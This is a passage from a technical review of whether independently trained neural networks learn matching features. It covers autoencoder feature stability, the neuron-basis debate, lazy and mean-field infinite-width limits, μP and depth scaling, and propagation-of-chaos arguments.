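The autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. Among nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Two autoencoders trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 dictionary entries each, shared 30%. Longer training raised the overlap and larger dictionaries lowered it. An older design, which penalises large activations instead of keeping only the k largest, was more stable. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space but should not be read as a list of the features the network truly uses.

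In a much larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 features, and found more recurrence. On average, a feature in one dictionary had a counterpart in another about 75% of the time. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. The cutoff was again a cosine of 0.7, but it applied only to the directions that rebuild the activations, which is an easier test than Paulo and Belrose's. The model and dictionary size also differed, so the 75% and the 42% are not directly comparable.

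The unstable features were also active less often, and many responded to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for the unstable features' lower activity, but removing them still changed the model's predictions much less.

These features were unstable as individual directions, but the subspaces they spanned recurred. The researchers showed how this can happen using artificial data generated from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had generic directions of their own, while the other twenty all lay in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the eighty almost every time, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. There are many equally good ways to choose directions within a plane, and different autoencoders ended up with different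 ones. More training may not remove the instability, since on GPT-2 the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

### Different networks or unstable autoencoders

When features from two networks fail to match, the networks may differ, or their autoencoders may have divided up the same information differently. Training a second autoencoder on the first network controls for this. Any mismatch between that network's two sets of features comes from the method, so only a larger mismatch between the two networks is evidence that they differ.

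In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) included this control when they compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which processes text by updating a running internal state. They trained an autoencoder at every layer of each model and recorded activations on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they found the most correlated feature anywhere in Mamba.

| What differed | Average best correlation |
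|---|---|
| Only the seed of the autoencoders | 0.81 |
| The seed of the language model | 0.76 |
| The architecture (Pythia and Mamba) | 0.74 |

The second row is the relevant one for the infinite-width account. Two training runs of the same design fell 0.24 short of perfect agreement, but two sets of autoencoders trained on a single run fell 0.19 short. Most of the mismatch therefore seems to come from the autoencoders, though this is only a rough estimate because correlations are not additive. By comparison, the raw neurons of Pythia and Mamba showed almost no similarity.

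Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so the search in the third row had twice as many candidates, which may make the effect of architecture look smaller than it is. A more serious problem is that the best matches were mostly simple features, active on one particular word, prefix or punctuation mark. Two networks trained on the same text could match on these without having learned much. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

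Comparing untrained networks would show how much of the agreement comes from the text alone. Gerasimov and colleagues did part of this test by training autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed, although automatic labelling still produced plausible descriptions of the features. So the text alone probably does not make a dictionary stable. However, they compared dictionaries trained on the same random network, and the full control would compare dictionaries from two different random networks.

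An average can also hide a minority of features that only one network has. To find them, one could train several autoencoders on each network, keep the features that appear in nearly all of the first network's autoencoders, and look for those features in the second network's. If one of them appeared in none of the second network's autoencoders, the networks would very likely differ.

Two studies from 2026 avoid matching by training one dictionary for several language models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) used four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but entry j was intended to represent the same thing in all four. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate ones. The activations of its entries were 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as those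 of separately trained dictionaries matched afterwards.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which trained adapters map the activations of different models into a common space and a single autoencoder extracts features from all of them. For matched inputs, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 most active features. The overlap was just as high for an OLMo model that the autoencoder was not trained on.

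Some of the agreement in these results comes from the method. Ognev and colleagues trained their encoders so that one model's features could rebuild another model's activations, and they acknowledge that some of their measures may reflect this. They also tested each model without input from the others, but only after training had aligned the encoders. The adapters raise the same problem. Both studies show that suitable maps can align the features of several models, much as stitching does for whole layers, but not that each network would have produced the same dictionary separately.

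### Whether the neuron is the right unit

Mean-field theory describes a layer by the distribution of its neurons' weights, so its basic unit is the neuron. If neurons are arbitrary mixtures of concepts, the theory could get this distribution right without explaining the features that interest people.

Anthropic (2023) stated the older view that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

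In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that first illustrated superposition. The essay attributes the messy late layers of Inception v1 to flaws in the architecture. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

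Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron) have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. These figures are preliminary and depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Someone who watched it develop would call that one job, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it a mixture. If any chain of associations counts as one job, it is hard to say what would count as a true mixture.

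A companion study relies less on such judgements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model and gave them to a second model, which predicted from them whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison. In a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing a neuron. The researchers concede that some neurons are mixtures.

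*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" in response to seemingly unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

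This resolves part of the disagreement, since a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have a consistent effect. But a hacking tool and an apostle have little in common besides a name, so whether this neuron represents one concept depends on whether one cares about the word or its meaning. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

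Researchers also disagree about how many neurons matter at any moment. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in 23 open models and found that many of them needed a far larger share of their neurons. The share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold.

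*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older vision model, neurons describe the representation less well than principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. Li and colleagues found low match rates in networks with nearly the same design as AlexNet, so their results may be weak evidence about newer networks.

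Even if most neurons respond to one clear feature, the same features need not recur in every run. Cammarata reports that a small network may have a single neuron for cars where a larger one has many neurons for particular kinds of car. Two networks of the same size trained from different seeds could also divide up cars differently, so that many neurons would have no match in the other network even though every neuron was easy to interpret.

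The low match rate in GPT-2 may also be partly due to how Gurnee and colleagues measured it. They correlated activations over all tokens, including the many on which a neuron was only weakly active. If weak activations matter as little as Tigges and colleagues found, two neurons could do the same job whenever they are strongly active and still fail the test. Researchers could find out how much of the mismatch is real by matching neurons on their strong activations and their effects on the output, across several seeds of a modern model.

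## Choosing the infinite-width limit

The limit that a network approaches as it widens depends on the rule for widening it. Each neuron added to a layer adds a term to the sums that the next layer computes, so theorists have to shrink something to keep those sums finite. They can shrink the output scale, the starting weights or the learning rate (the size of each training step), at different rates as the width grows. The resulting infinite networks differ in their features, and in some of them the features never change during training.

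### How far each weight moves

Take the small network again, f(x) = s Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x), with starting weights of about size 1 at every width. Suppose gradient descent takes one step on a single example x, with learning rate η. Let e be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which measures how wrong the network is. The incoming weights of neuron i change by

Δwᵢ = −η e s aᵢ φ′(wᵢ · x) x,

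where φ′ is the slope of φ. Leaving out everything that doesn't depend on N, each weight moves by about ηs.

This movement changes neuron i's contribution to the output by −η e s² aᵢ² φ′(wᵢ · x)² ‖x‖². Because of the squares, all N contributions change in the same direction, and together they change the output by about ηs²N. For the network to learn at a steady pace at every width, this total must stay near 1, so η must be about 1/(s²N). Each weight then moves by about 1/(sN).

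| | s = 1/√N | s = 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | constant | proportional to N |
| Movement of each weight at N = 100 | 0.1 | about 1 |
| Movement of each weight at N = 10,000 | 0.01 | about 1 |
| Change in the output | about 1 | about 1 |
| Size of the output before training | about 1 | about 1/√N |

The 1/√N column leads to the lazy limit. At N = 10,000, each neuron changes by about 0.01 and its output is scaled by 0.01, so it changes the network's output by about 0.0001. Added together, 10,000 such changes come to 1, so the network learns even though no neuron changes noticeably. The 1/N column leads to the mean-field limit, in which each neuron has to change substantially because its share of the output is so small.

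The scale s = 1/N is the boundary between two regimes. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that a two-layer network becomes lazy if sN grows without bound and the neurons' starting contributions average to zero. If s shrinks faster than 1/N, the weights have to move further and further as the network widens, and no stable limit of this kind exists.

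### The neural tangent kernel

A step on one example also changes the output on other inputs. The neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, measures by how much. To compute it for inputs x and x′, one takes the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights at each input, and then the inner product of the two gradients. For the small network with s = 1/√N, this gives

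Θ(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ [φ(wᵢ · x) φ(wᵢ · x′) + aᵢ² φ′(wᵢ · x) φ′(wᵢ · x′) (x · x′)].

The first part is the feature kernel K, which comes from training the output weights. The second comes from training the incoming weights. A small step on x′ changes the output on x by −η e Θ(x, x′), so an error on one photograph mostly affects the outputs on photographs that are similar to it under Θ.

In an ordinary network, Θ changes as the weights change. In the lazy limit the weights move too little to affect it, and concentration makes it the same for every seed, as Atanasov and colleagues point out. Training then amounts to a kernel method, which fits the examples using a fixed table of similarities. This makes the lazy limit easy to analyse, and for squared error and small steps, theorists can write a formula for the trained network's outputs.

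The lazy limit predicts that wide networks with different seeds have the same feature kernel, which is the kernel they had before training. A network trained to tell cats from dogs would therefore have the same features as one trained on randomly shuffled labels, or one with no training at all. If two real networks both develop a detector for dog faces, the lazy limit can't explain the match, because networks in that limit don't develop new features.

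In the lazy limit, networks trained from different seeds can produce different outputs. With s = 1/√N, the untrained network computes a random function of about size 1, and some of this randomness remains after training. In the mean-field limit, the initial function shrinks to zero.

### One network at two scales

The experiment with three target neurons shows how the output scale determines whether training is lazy. Simon and colleagues set s = α/N, with N = 200 and α equal to either 0.1 or 30. The estimate 1/(sN) becomes 1/α, so at α = 30 each weight should move by only about 0.03. The two runs lie outside the range between the standard scales, since α = 0.1 is below the mean-field scale, α = 1, and α = 30 is above s = 1/√N, which at this width means α = √200, or about 14. The same 200 neurons can be lazy or not, which supports Chizat and colleagues' argument that laziness comes from the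 scale, not the number of neurons. They showed that almost any model trained by gradient descent becomes lazy if its output is multiplied by a large enough number, provided the output starts near zero.

The original version of the experiment used 20 neurons and 15 training points. Chizat and colleagues varied the size of the starting weights instead of the output scale. This has a similar effect, because multiplying all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network by λ multiplies its output by λ². Both the lazy and the non-lazy network fitted the training points almost perfectly, so the training loss did not distinguish them.

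With 100-dimensional inputs, 50 neurons and 1,000 examples, test loss rose with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the loss of a fully linearised network. In a separate comparison of different widths, networks with the 1/√N scale did worse on test data as they widened, while for networks with the 1/N scale, test loss stayed close to zero.

The team then tried image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A widened VGG-11 network got 89.7% of test images right with ordinary training and 61.7% when made lazy. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. These gaps overstate how much learned features help. The lazy networks got only 61% and 55% of their training images right, which suggests an optimisation problem, and other methods with fixed features scored 82–84% on the test images. Still, no method with fixed features matched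 the ordinary networks.

Comparisons of this kind can also go wrong if the training setup isn't adjusted for α. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* recommends subtracting the network's starting output and multiplying the learning rate by 1/α². Otherwise, networks with a large α take steps that are too big, and networks with a small α train too slowly.

Atanasov and colleagues widened a CIFAR-10 classifier in two ways, starting from the same 64-channel network. Test loss rose with width under the scaling that leads to the lazy limit, and fell under μP, which keeps features changing during training. Since larger models generally perform better in practice, this counts against the lazy limit as a description of them. The experiment also shows that a network's infinite-width limit depends on the rule used to widen it.

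### The mean-field equation

In 2018, four groups worked out the limit with the 1/N scale for networks with one hidden layer: Chizat and Bach, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, and Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*. Mei and colleagues compare the neurons to a gas of particles. Each neuron's weights, θ = (a, w), give its position, and the neuron distribution ρ gives the density of the gas. With a constant learning-rate schedule, training changes the density according to

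∂ρ/∂t = 2 ∇ · (ρ ∇Ψ), where Ψ(θ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(θ′) dθ′.

Every neuron moves downhill on the landscape Ψ, and the equation for this motion does not contain N. The term V is low where a neuron's output rises and falls with the target, so it draws neurons towards useful positions. U is high when two neurons respond in the same way to the same inputs, so it tends to drive similar neurons apart. Since Ψ depends on the whole population, the landscape changes as the neurons move.

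The equation does not guarantee that the neurons find the best arrangement. Neurons move continuously, so if they start in two separate clumps, none can pass from one to the other while the clumps stay apart. The result can therefore depend on the distribution of the starting weights as well as on the data, and networks that start from different distributions can have different limits.

Mei and colleagues checked the equation on a network with 800 neurons and 40-dimensional inputs. The network had to tell apart two clouds of points with the same centre, one much more spread out than the other. During training, the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors closely followed the predicted distribution. But Mei and colleagues call the task unrealistic, and the symmetry of the data reduced the prediction to a single number per neuron. Their proof also requires that training never reuses an example,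 that the steps are small, and that there are many more neurons than weights per neuron.

The same equation gives the lazy limit. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* multiplies the output by an adjustable factor α and the neurons' speed by 1/α. The output still changes at the same pace, but the neurons' speed approaches zero as α grows.

### Deep networks and μP

Dividing every sum by N works for two-layer networks but not for deep ones, which have an N × N table of weights between consecutive hidden layers. Before training, the N terms of each sum have random signs and add up to only about √N, so dividing by N shrinks the signal by a factor of √N at every such layer. Yang and Hu (2020) report in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that some earlier extensions of mean-field theory had this flaw, and that in the limit, training did not change the network's function.

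Yang and Hu classified the rules in which the starting weights, the learning rate and a fixed multiplier on each layer's weights all vary as powers of N. They discarded rules that make activations or outputs grow without bound, or that leave the function unchanged during training. They proved that under every remaining rule, either the last hidden layer's features and feature kernel change during training, or the network trains like a fixed kernel method, but not both. The proof covers fully connected networks with a tanh or smoothed ReLU nonlinearity, trained for a number of steps that does not grow with width.

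With the default settings of common software, networks become lazy in the infinite-width limit. These settings start the hidden weights at about 1/√N and use one learning rate, η, for all layers. A step then changes the output by about ηN, so η has to shrink as 1/N to keep that change bounded. At that learning rate, the activations change by only about 1/√N. Networks with default settings can still learn features at ordinary widths, but this learning fades as they widen.

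Yang and Hu proposed the maximal update parameterisation, μP, as a replacement. For plain gradient descent, its rules are as follows.

| Weights | Typical starting size | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| From the input to the first hidden layer | 1 | proportional to N |
| Between hidden layers | 1/√N | constant |
| From the last hidden layer to the output | 1/N | proportional to 1/N |

The middle row shows why the movement of individual weights is a poor test of laziness in a deep network. At N = 10,000, a weight between hidden layers starts at about 0.01 and changes by only about 0.0001. But the starting weights have random signs and partly cancel, so together they contribute about √N × 1/√N = 1 to the next layer. The changes line up with the incoming activations, so they add up to about N × 1/N = 1. The activations therefore change substantially even though each weight moves by only 1% of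 its size. Testing whether a deep network is lazy requires measuring changes in its activations or its feature kernel.

μP is "maximal" because it lets every layer's updates affect the activations as much as they can without making them blow up. Yang and Hu proved that no other stable rule in their class does this for all layers, apart from equivalent ways of writing the same rule. Weaker rules can still produce some feature learning. For example, if one takes the default settings, divides the output by √N and keeps the learning rate constant, the later layers learn features but the first hidden layer stays random in the limit. A theory based on that rule could not explain the features of early layers, which were the ones that matched best across seeds in the study by Li and colleagues. With one hidden layer, μP is the same as the mean-field limit.

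### The word-embedding experiment

Yang and Hu tested their limit on Word2Vec, a method that represents each word by a vector. The vectors come from the hidden layer of a network trained to predict a word from the words around it. Good vectors can solve analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "queen" as "man" relates to "woman". The table gives the percentage of analogies solved after training on two extracts from Wikipedia.

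| Training text | Width 256 | Width 1,024 | μP limit | Lazy limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | 41.58 | 42.56 | 43.31 | 0 |
| fil9 (larger) | 54.24 | 55.69 | 56.45 | 0 |

The finite networks approached the μP limit from below as they widened. The lazy limit's zeros come from a calculation. The network receives each word as a separate input that resembles no other, so the starting vectors are random and unrelated. A lazy network never changes them, and on text8 it would have to guess among about 71,000 words. Fixed features work better on images, because similar pictures already have similar pixels. Word embeddings are therefore close to the worst case for the lazy limit, but they show feature learning clearly, since any relation between the vectors for "king" and "queen" has to come from training.

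Yang and Hu used a linear network, with no φ, in this experiment because the computation needed to find the exact limit of most nonlinear networks grows exponentially with the number of training steps. They also checked some networks with a quadratic φ against the theory, but only for a few steps. The experiment therefore shows that an infinitely wide network can learn useful features and that finite ones can come close to its accuracy, but not that the limit captures the more complicated features of a modern network.

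### Depth

Most modern deep networks are residual. They consist of L blocks, each of which adds its output to a running vector h instead of replacing it:

h → h + β g(h).

Here g is the layer or layers inside the block. If β stayed constant, the running vector would grow with every added block, so theorists shrink β as L grows. They disagree about whether to use 1/√L or 1/L.

The argument resembles the one for width. Before training, the blocks' contributions point in unrelated directions, so their sum has size about β√L. The changes from training tend to point in the same direction, so to change the final vector by about 1, each block's own output g(h) has to change by about 1/(βL). With β = 1/√L, this change is about 0.1 in a network of 100 blocks and smaller in deeper networks. With β = 1/L, it is about 1 at any depth.

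The two choices also make an infinitely deep network behave differently. With 1/√L, the random contributions still add up to about 1, and Simon and colleagues describe the running vector as diffusing from block to block. With 1/L, the random contributions add up to almost nothing, and the vector changes smoothly with depth.

The evidence for 1/√L comes mainly from simple blocks. In *Tensor Programs VI* (2023), which used residual networks with 8 to 1,024 one-layer blocks, the best learning rate shifted as the networks deepened without depth scaling. It stayed steady with 1/√L and a matching rule for the learning rate. *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023) reports similar results for convolutional networks and vision transformers. In the linear networks of *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025), activity diverged with a constant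 β, but 1/√L gave a well-defined limit.

The output of a one-layer block is a linear function of the block's own weights, but in a block with two or more layers, changes in one layer's weights multiply changes in another's. *Don't be lazy* (2025) shows that this nonlinear part of learning becomes negligible under 1/√L scaling. It shrinks as 1/√L relative to the linear part, so in a network of 100 blocks it is down to roughly a tenth. The whole network's features still change, but each block responds to its own weight changes as a lazy network would, which only 1/L scaling avoids.

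Transformer blocks have several layers, which favours 1/L. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) finds that, on transformers similar to GPT-2, the best learning rate stays the same as depth changes under 1/L but shifts under 1/√L. *GQA-μP* (2026) derives 1/L without assuming that blocks should not be lazy.

A steady learning rate is only indirect evidence. In *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025), which used a different optimiser, the best learning rate stayed about the same under every residual scaling tried, including none. Simon and colleagues say it is unclear which depth limit matters more, although they note that the two lead transformers to qualitatively different solutions. For transformers, the case for 1/L seems stronger because it rests on how multi-layer blocks learn as well as on learning rates, but nobody has settled the question by comparing the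 features themselves.

### When width is not the only thing that grows

If both the width N and the depth L go to infinity, the order can matter. In a deep network without residual connections, each layer multiplies the size of the activations by a random factor that varies by about 1/√N. Over L layers, these variations build up to about √(L/N). The variation disappears if N goes to infinity first, and grows without bound if L does. If N and L grow in proportion, separate runs continue to differ however large the networks become. With 50 layers of 500 neurons, √(L/N) is about 0.3.

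Suitable residual scaling can remove this problem. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, studied one-layer blocks with β = 1/√L. On CIFAR-10, the difference between finite networks and the limit shrank roughly as 1/L + 1/N before and after training, which suggests that the order of the limits does not matter there. They also trained networks of width 128 without the depth scaling. Those without residual connections made little progress when deep, and those with residual connections eventually overfitted, whereas networks with the depth scaling improved with depth.

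The amount of data is a harder problem. The standard limits keep the training examples fixed while the network widens, but developers of large models usually increase the data along with model size. Simon and colleagues point out that these limits can't describe how the loss falls as model and data grow together, because an infinitely wide network can fit any fixed set of examples perfectly. They suggest that describing this fall probably requires a joint limit, in which both go to infinity at a fixed ratio.

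A joint limit could weaken the prediction that separate runs agree. For P inputs, the feature kernel has P² entries, each of which varies between seeds by about 1/√N. This variation becomes negligible as N grows with P fixed, but if P grows too, the small errors can add up across the kernel. Suppose that the neurons' responses to different inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With P fixed and N infinite, the kernel has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so all its eigenvalues are 1. The eigenvalues measure how strongly the layer's activity varies along each of the kernel's main directions. When N = P, they spread between about 0 and 4, however large N and P are, by a standard result from random matrix theory. Two seeds would then give nearly the same kernel entry for any given pair of inputs, but different strongest directions in the data.

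Real activations are strongly correlated, so a few dominant directions could still recur while the many weak ones differ. Researchers who compare only the largest directions, or only a few test inputs, might miss the disagreement. This matters most for language models, which have thousands of neurons per layer but can be trained on trillions of tokens.

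## Deriving agreement between training runs from the mean-field limit

The mean-field limit gives a reason to expect separate training runs to agree as the width grows and the data stay fixed. In a wide layer, the other neurons affect any one neuron only through their average. With enough neurons, this average is almost the same in every run, so neurons with the same weights receive almost the same updates, and the weights end up distributed in almost the same way.

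### One neuron among many

Let θᵢ = (aᵢ, wᵢ) stand for the weights of neuron i in the small network, with the output scale set to 1/N. For squared error and small steps, gradient descent moves the neuron with velocity

dθᵢ/dt = −2 [∇V(θᵢ) + (1/N) Σⱼ ∇U(θᵢ, θⱼ)],

where both gradients are with respect to θᵢ. As in the equation of Mei and colleagues, V draws neurons towards useful positions and U drives similar ones apart. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, each one supplies only 1/4,096 of the average over j, so no neuron has much effect on any other.

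Before training, the neurons' weights are drawn independently from a starting distribution ρ₀. By concentration, the average over N draws differs from the average over ρ₀ by only about 1/√N. This difference vanishes in the limit, and the neuron distribution follows the mean-field equation, ∂ρ/∂t = 2 ∇ · (ρ ∇Ψ), exactly. The distribution ρ determines the landscape Ψ, which determines how the neurons move and therefore how ρ changes. This process has no randomness, so ρ₀ and the data determine how ρ evolves, and the seed determines only which N points of ρ₀ the network starts from.

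This is not yet a proof, because the neurons of a real network stop being independent after the first step. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, deal with this by giving each real neuron an imaginary partner. The partner starts with the same weights but moves under the infinite-width average. Partners don't affect one another, so they remain independent draws from ρ throughout training. The gap Δᵢ between neuron i and its partner starts at zero and then changes roughly as

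dΔᵢ/dt = Dᵢ Δᵢ − (1/N) Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ Δⱼ + εᵢ.

The term εᵢ is the sampling error, about 1/√N, which arises because N neurons never reproduce ρ exactly. A finite training set adds a similar error. The term with Dᵢ arises because a displaced neuron is on a slightly different slope from its partner, and the sum over j adds up the effects of every other neuron's displacement. As long as the gaps stay small, the real neurons are almost independent draws from ρ as well.

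Mathematicians call this result propagation of chaos. "Chaos" is a term from the theory of gases for statistical independence, and "propagation" means that neurons that start out independent remain nearly so. Equivalently, the actual distribution of the N neurons converges to the fixed distribution ρ as N grows. Mei and colleagues proved this for any fixed length of training.

The result covers runs whose starting weights are drawn from the same distribution, ρ₀. In one example, Mei and colleagues trained 800 neurons to separate two clouds of points, using a nonlinearity that falls before it rises. They drew the starting weights from a narrow distribution in one run and from one four times as wide in another. One run reached a low loss and the other got stuck at a high one, and the mean-field equation predicted both outcomes.

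Random noise can remove this dependence on the start. Mei and colleagues proved that if every step adds a little noise and also shrinks the weights slightly, the infinite-width equation has a single final distribution, ρ\*, which it reaches from any reasonable start. It satisfies

ρ\*(θ) ∝ exp(−β Ψ(θ)),

where Ψ, which here includes a penalty on large weights, itself depends on ρ\*, and a larger β means less noise. Reaching it may take a time that grows exponentially with the number of weights per neuron, so this is little comfort for networks with thousands of weights per neuron.

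### Shared geometry without shared neurons

The statistics of averages determine how closely two runs agree at a given width. *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training* (Descours and Lacour, 2026) proves a central limit theorem for networks with one hidden layer, trained on random examples. In a network with N hidden neurons, any sufficiently smooth quantity computed from the neuron distribution has a Gaussian error around its limiting value that shrinks as 1/√N. The variance of this error comes partly from the starting weights and partly from the random choice of examples during training.

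An entry of the feature kernel is an average of this kind. If each neuron's contribution to the entry, φ(wᵢ · x) φ(wᵢ · x′), has a standard deviation of 1, the entry has a standard deviation of 1/√N across runs. The difference between two runs has twice the variance, so its standard deviation is √(2/N), which is 0.125 at width 128 and 0.022 at width 4,096.

None of this implies that a neuron in one run has a counterpart in the other. Suppose the neurons' incoming weight vectors are spread evenly over all directions in a 512-dimensional space. The cosine between two such directions is typically about 1/√512, or 0.04. If the other run has N neurons, the closest match to a given neuron has an average cosine of at most √(2 ln N / 512). For 4,096 neurons, this bound is 0.18, and the actual average is about 0.16.

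| Width | Typical difference between two runs in a kernel entry | Cosine between a neuron and its best match |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4,096 | 0.022 | 0.16 |
| 65,536 | 0.006 | 0.19 |

As width grows, the kernels from different training runs converge quickly, but their individual neurons still don't match closely. A layer would need more than 10³³ neurons to contain a match with a cosine similarity of even 0.5.

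The outcome is different if the distribution consists of a few tight clusters. Suppose there are ten, each with a tenth of the population. At width 4,096, every run puts about 410 neurons in each cluster, give or take 19. One-to-one matching would then find a near-identical twin for about 97% of the neurons, and the rest would go unmatched only because the clusters differ slightly in size. (A cluster so rare that a run contains only one or two of its neurons could be missing from the next run altogether.)

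The limit therefore predicts that training runs share a kernel in both cases, but share neurons only in the second. Both cases occur in solvable examples. Mei and colleagues studied two clouds of points that share a centre and differ moderately in spread. They found that the best neuron distribution is uniform over a sphere, with weight vectors of equal length pointing in every direction. A finite set of neurons can only approximate this distribution, and each run does so with different points on the sphere. With their 800 neurons in 40 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a neuron and its best match in another run would be only about 0.5.

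Neurons form clusters when the landscape has a stable low point. Mei and colleagues showed that if all the neurons start close enough to such a point, they converge on it exponentially fast. The network of 200 neurons that learned to imitate three target neurons is probably an example, since its weight vectors gathered around three directions. Glasgow and colleagues rely on the same effect in their analysis, where the landscape curves upwards around each target neuron and so shrinks the random displacements of nearby neurons.

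Many real layers may lie in between. If the weight vectors varied in only 30 of the 512 dimensions, the best match among 4,096 neurons would have a cosine of about 0.6. The limit is therefore compatible with the low share of universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2, but it would also be compatible with a high share. Neuron matching can test the limit only if the shape of the predicted distribution is known beforehand.

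### The equations for deep networks

A neuron in the second hidden layer has one incoming weight for each neuron in the first. Since the first layers of two training runs contain different neurons, the incoming weights of a second-layer neuron from one run have no coordinates in common with those from the other, and it isn't obvious what it would mean for them to come from the same distribution.

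In *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022), Bordelon and Pehlevan avoid this problem by describing a neuron by its responses to the training inputs instead of its weights. Let h(x, t) be the weighted sum that a neuron receives on input x at training time t, so its activation is φ(h(x, t)). Let g(x, t) be the neuron's backward signal, which measures how much the network's output would change with a small change in h. Both can be compared across runs because the runs use the same inputs.

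Each step of gradient descent changes the weight between two neurons in proportion to the backward signal of the receiving neuron times the activation of the sending one. The weights at time t are therefore the starting weights plus the sum of all these products. Multiplying by the current activations of the layer below gives, apart from constants,

h(x, t) = χ(x, t) + γ Σₓ′ ∫₀ᵗ Δ(x′, s) g(x′, s) K(x, t; x′, s) ds.

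Here χ is the part that comes from the starting weights, and Δ(x′, s) is the error on training input x′ at time s. K is the feature kernel of the layer below, extended to compare activations at different times. γ sets the strength of feature learning, and γ = 0 gives the lazy limit. The trained weights no longer appear in the formula. The neurons of the layer below affect the part that training adds only through K, just as the neurons of the small network affected each other only through an average.

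A similar equation gives g in terms of the layer above and a gradient kernel G, the average product of backward signals. In the infinite-width limit, χ is the sum of a Gaussian variable, whose covariance is the kernel K of the layer below, and a correction. The correction is necessary because the same starting weights carry signals both forwards and backwards. Every neuron in a layer is then an independent draw from one distribution of histories, and the layer's own kernel is an average over that distribution:

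K(x, t; x′, s) = ⟨φ(h(x, t)) φ(h(x′, s))⟩.

One can generate typical neurons from the kernels and compute the kernels from typical neurons, so Bordelon and Pehlevan solve the equations by iteration. They guess the kernels, use them to draw many single-neuron histories, average over these to get better kernels, and repeat until the kernels stop changing. For μP networks this gives the same limit that Yang and Hu derived, but the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of training steps, whereas the time for the exact calculation grows exponentially.

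The argument that the kernels are the same in every run comes from statistical physics. The probability of a history of the kernels takes the form exp(N S), where N is the network's width and S depends on the history but not on N. As N grows, the probability concentrates near the dominant history, so random starting weights lead to predictable kernels. The derivation keeps the number of training inputs and the training time fixed as N grows.

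Bordelon and Pehlevan checked the solution on a network with three hidden layers, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. The predicted kernels and distributions of h matched those of a network of width 2,500. When they varied the width, the kernels matched nearly perfectly at about 500 neurons per layer. The feature kernel deviated more in later layers, where randomness from earlier layers accumulates. Ten images give a very small kernel, so this is a test of the mathematics more than of realistic training.

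Pehlevan and Bordelon (2023), in *Lecture Notes on Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks*, solve one case by hand: a network with one hidden layer, no nonlinearity, and training inputs that are unrelated to one another. Its kernel starts with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Training strengthens the kernel only along the direction given by the list of labels y, where its strength rises from 1 to

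√(1 + γ² ‖y‖²).

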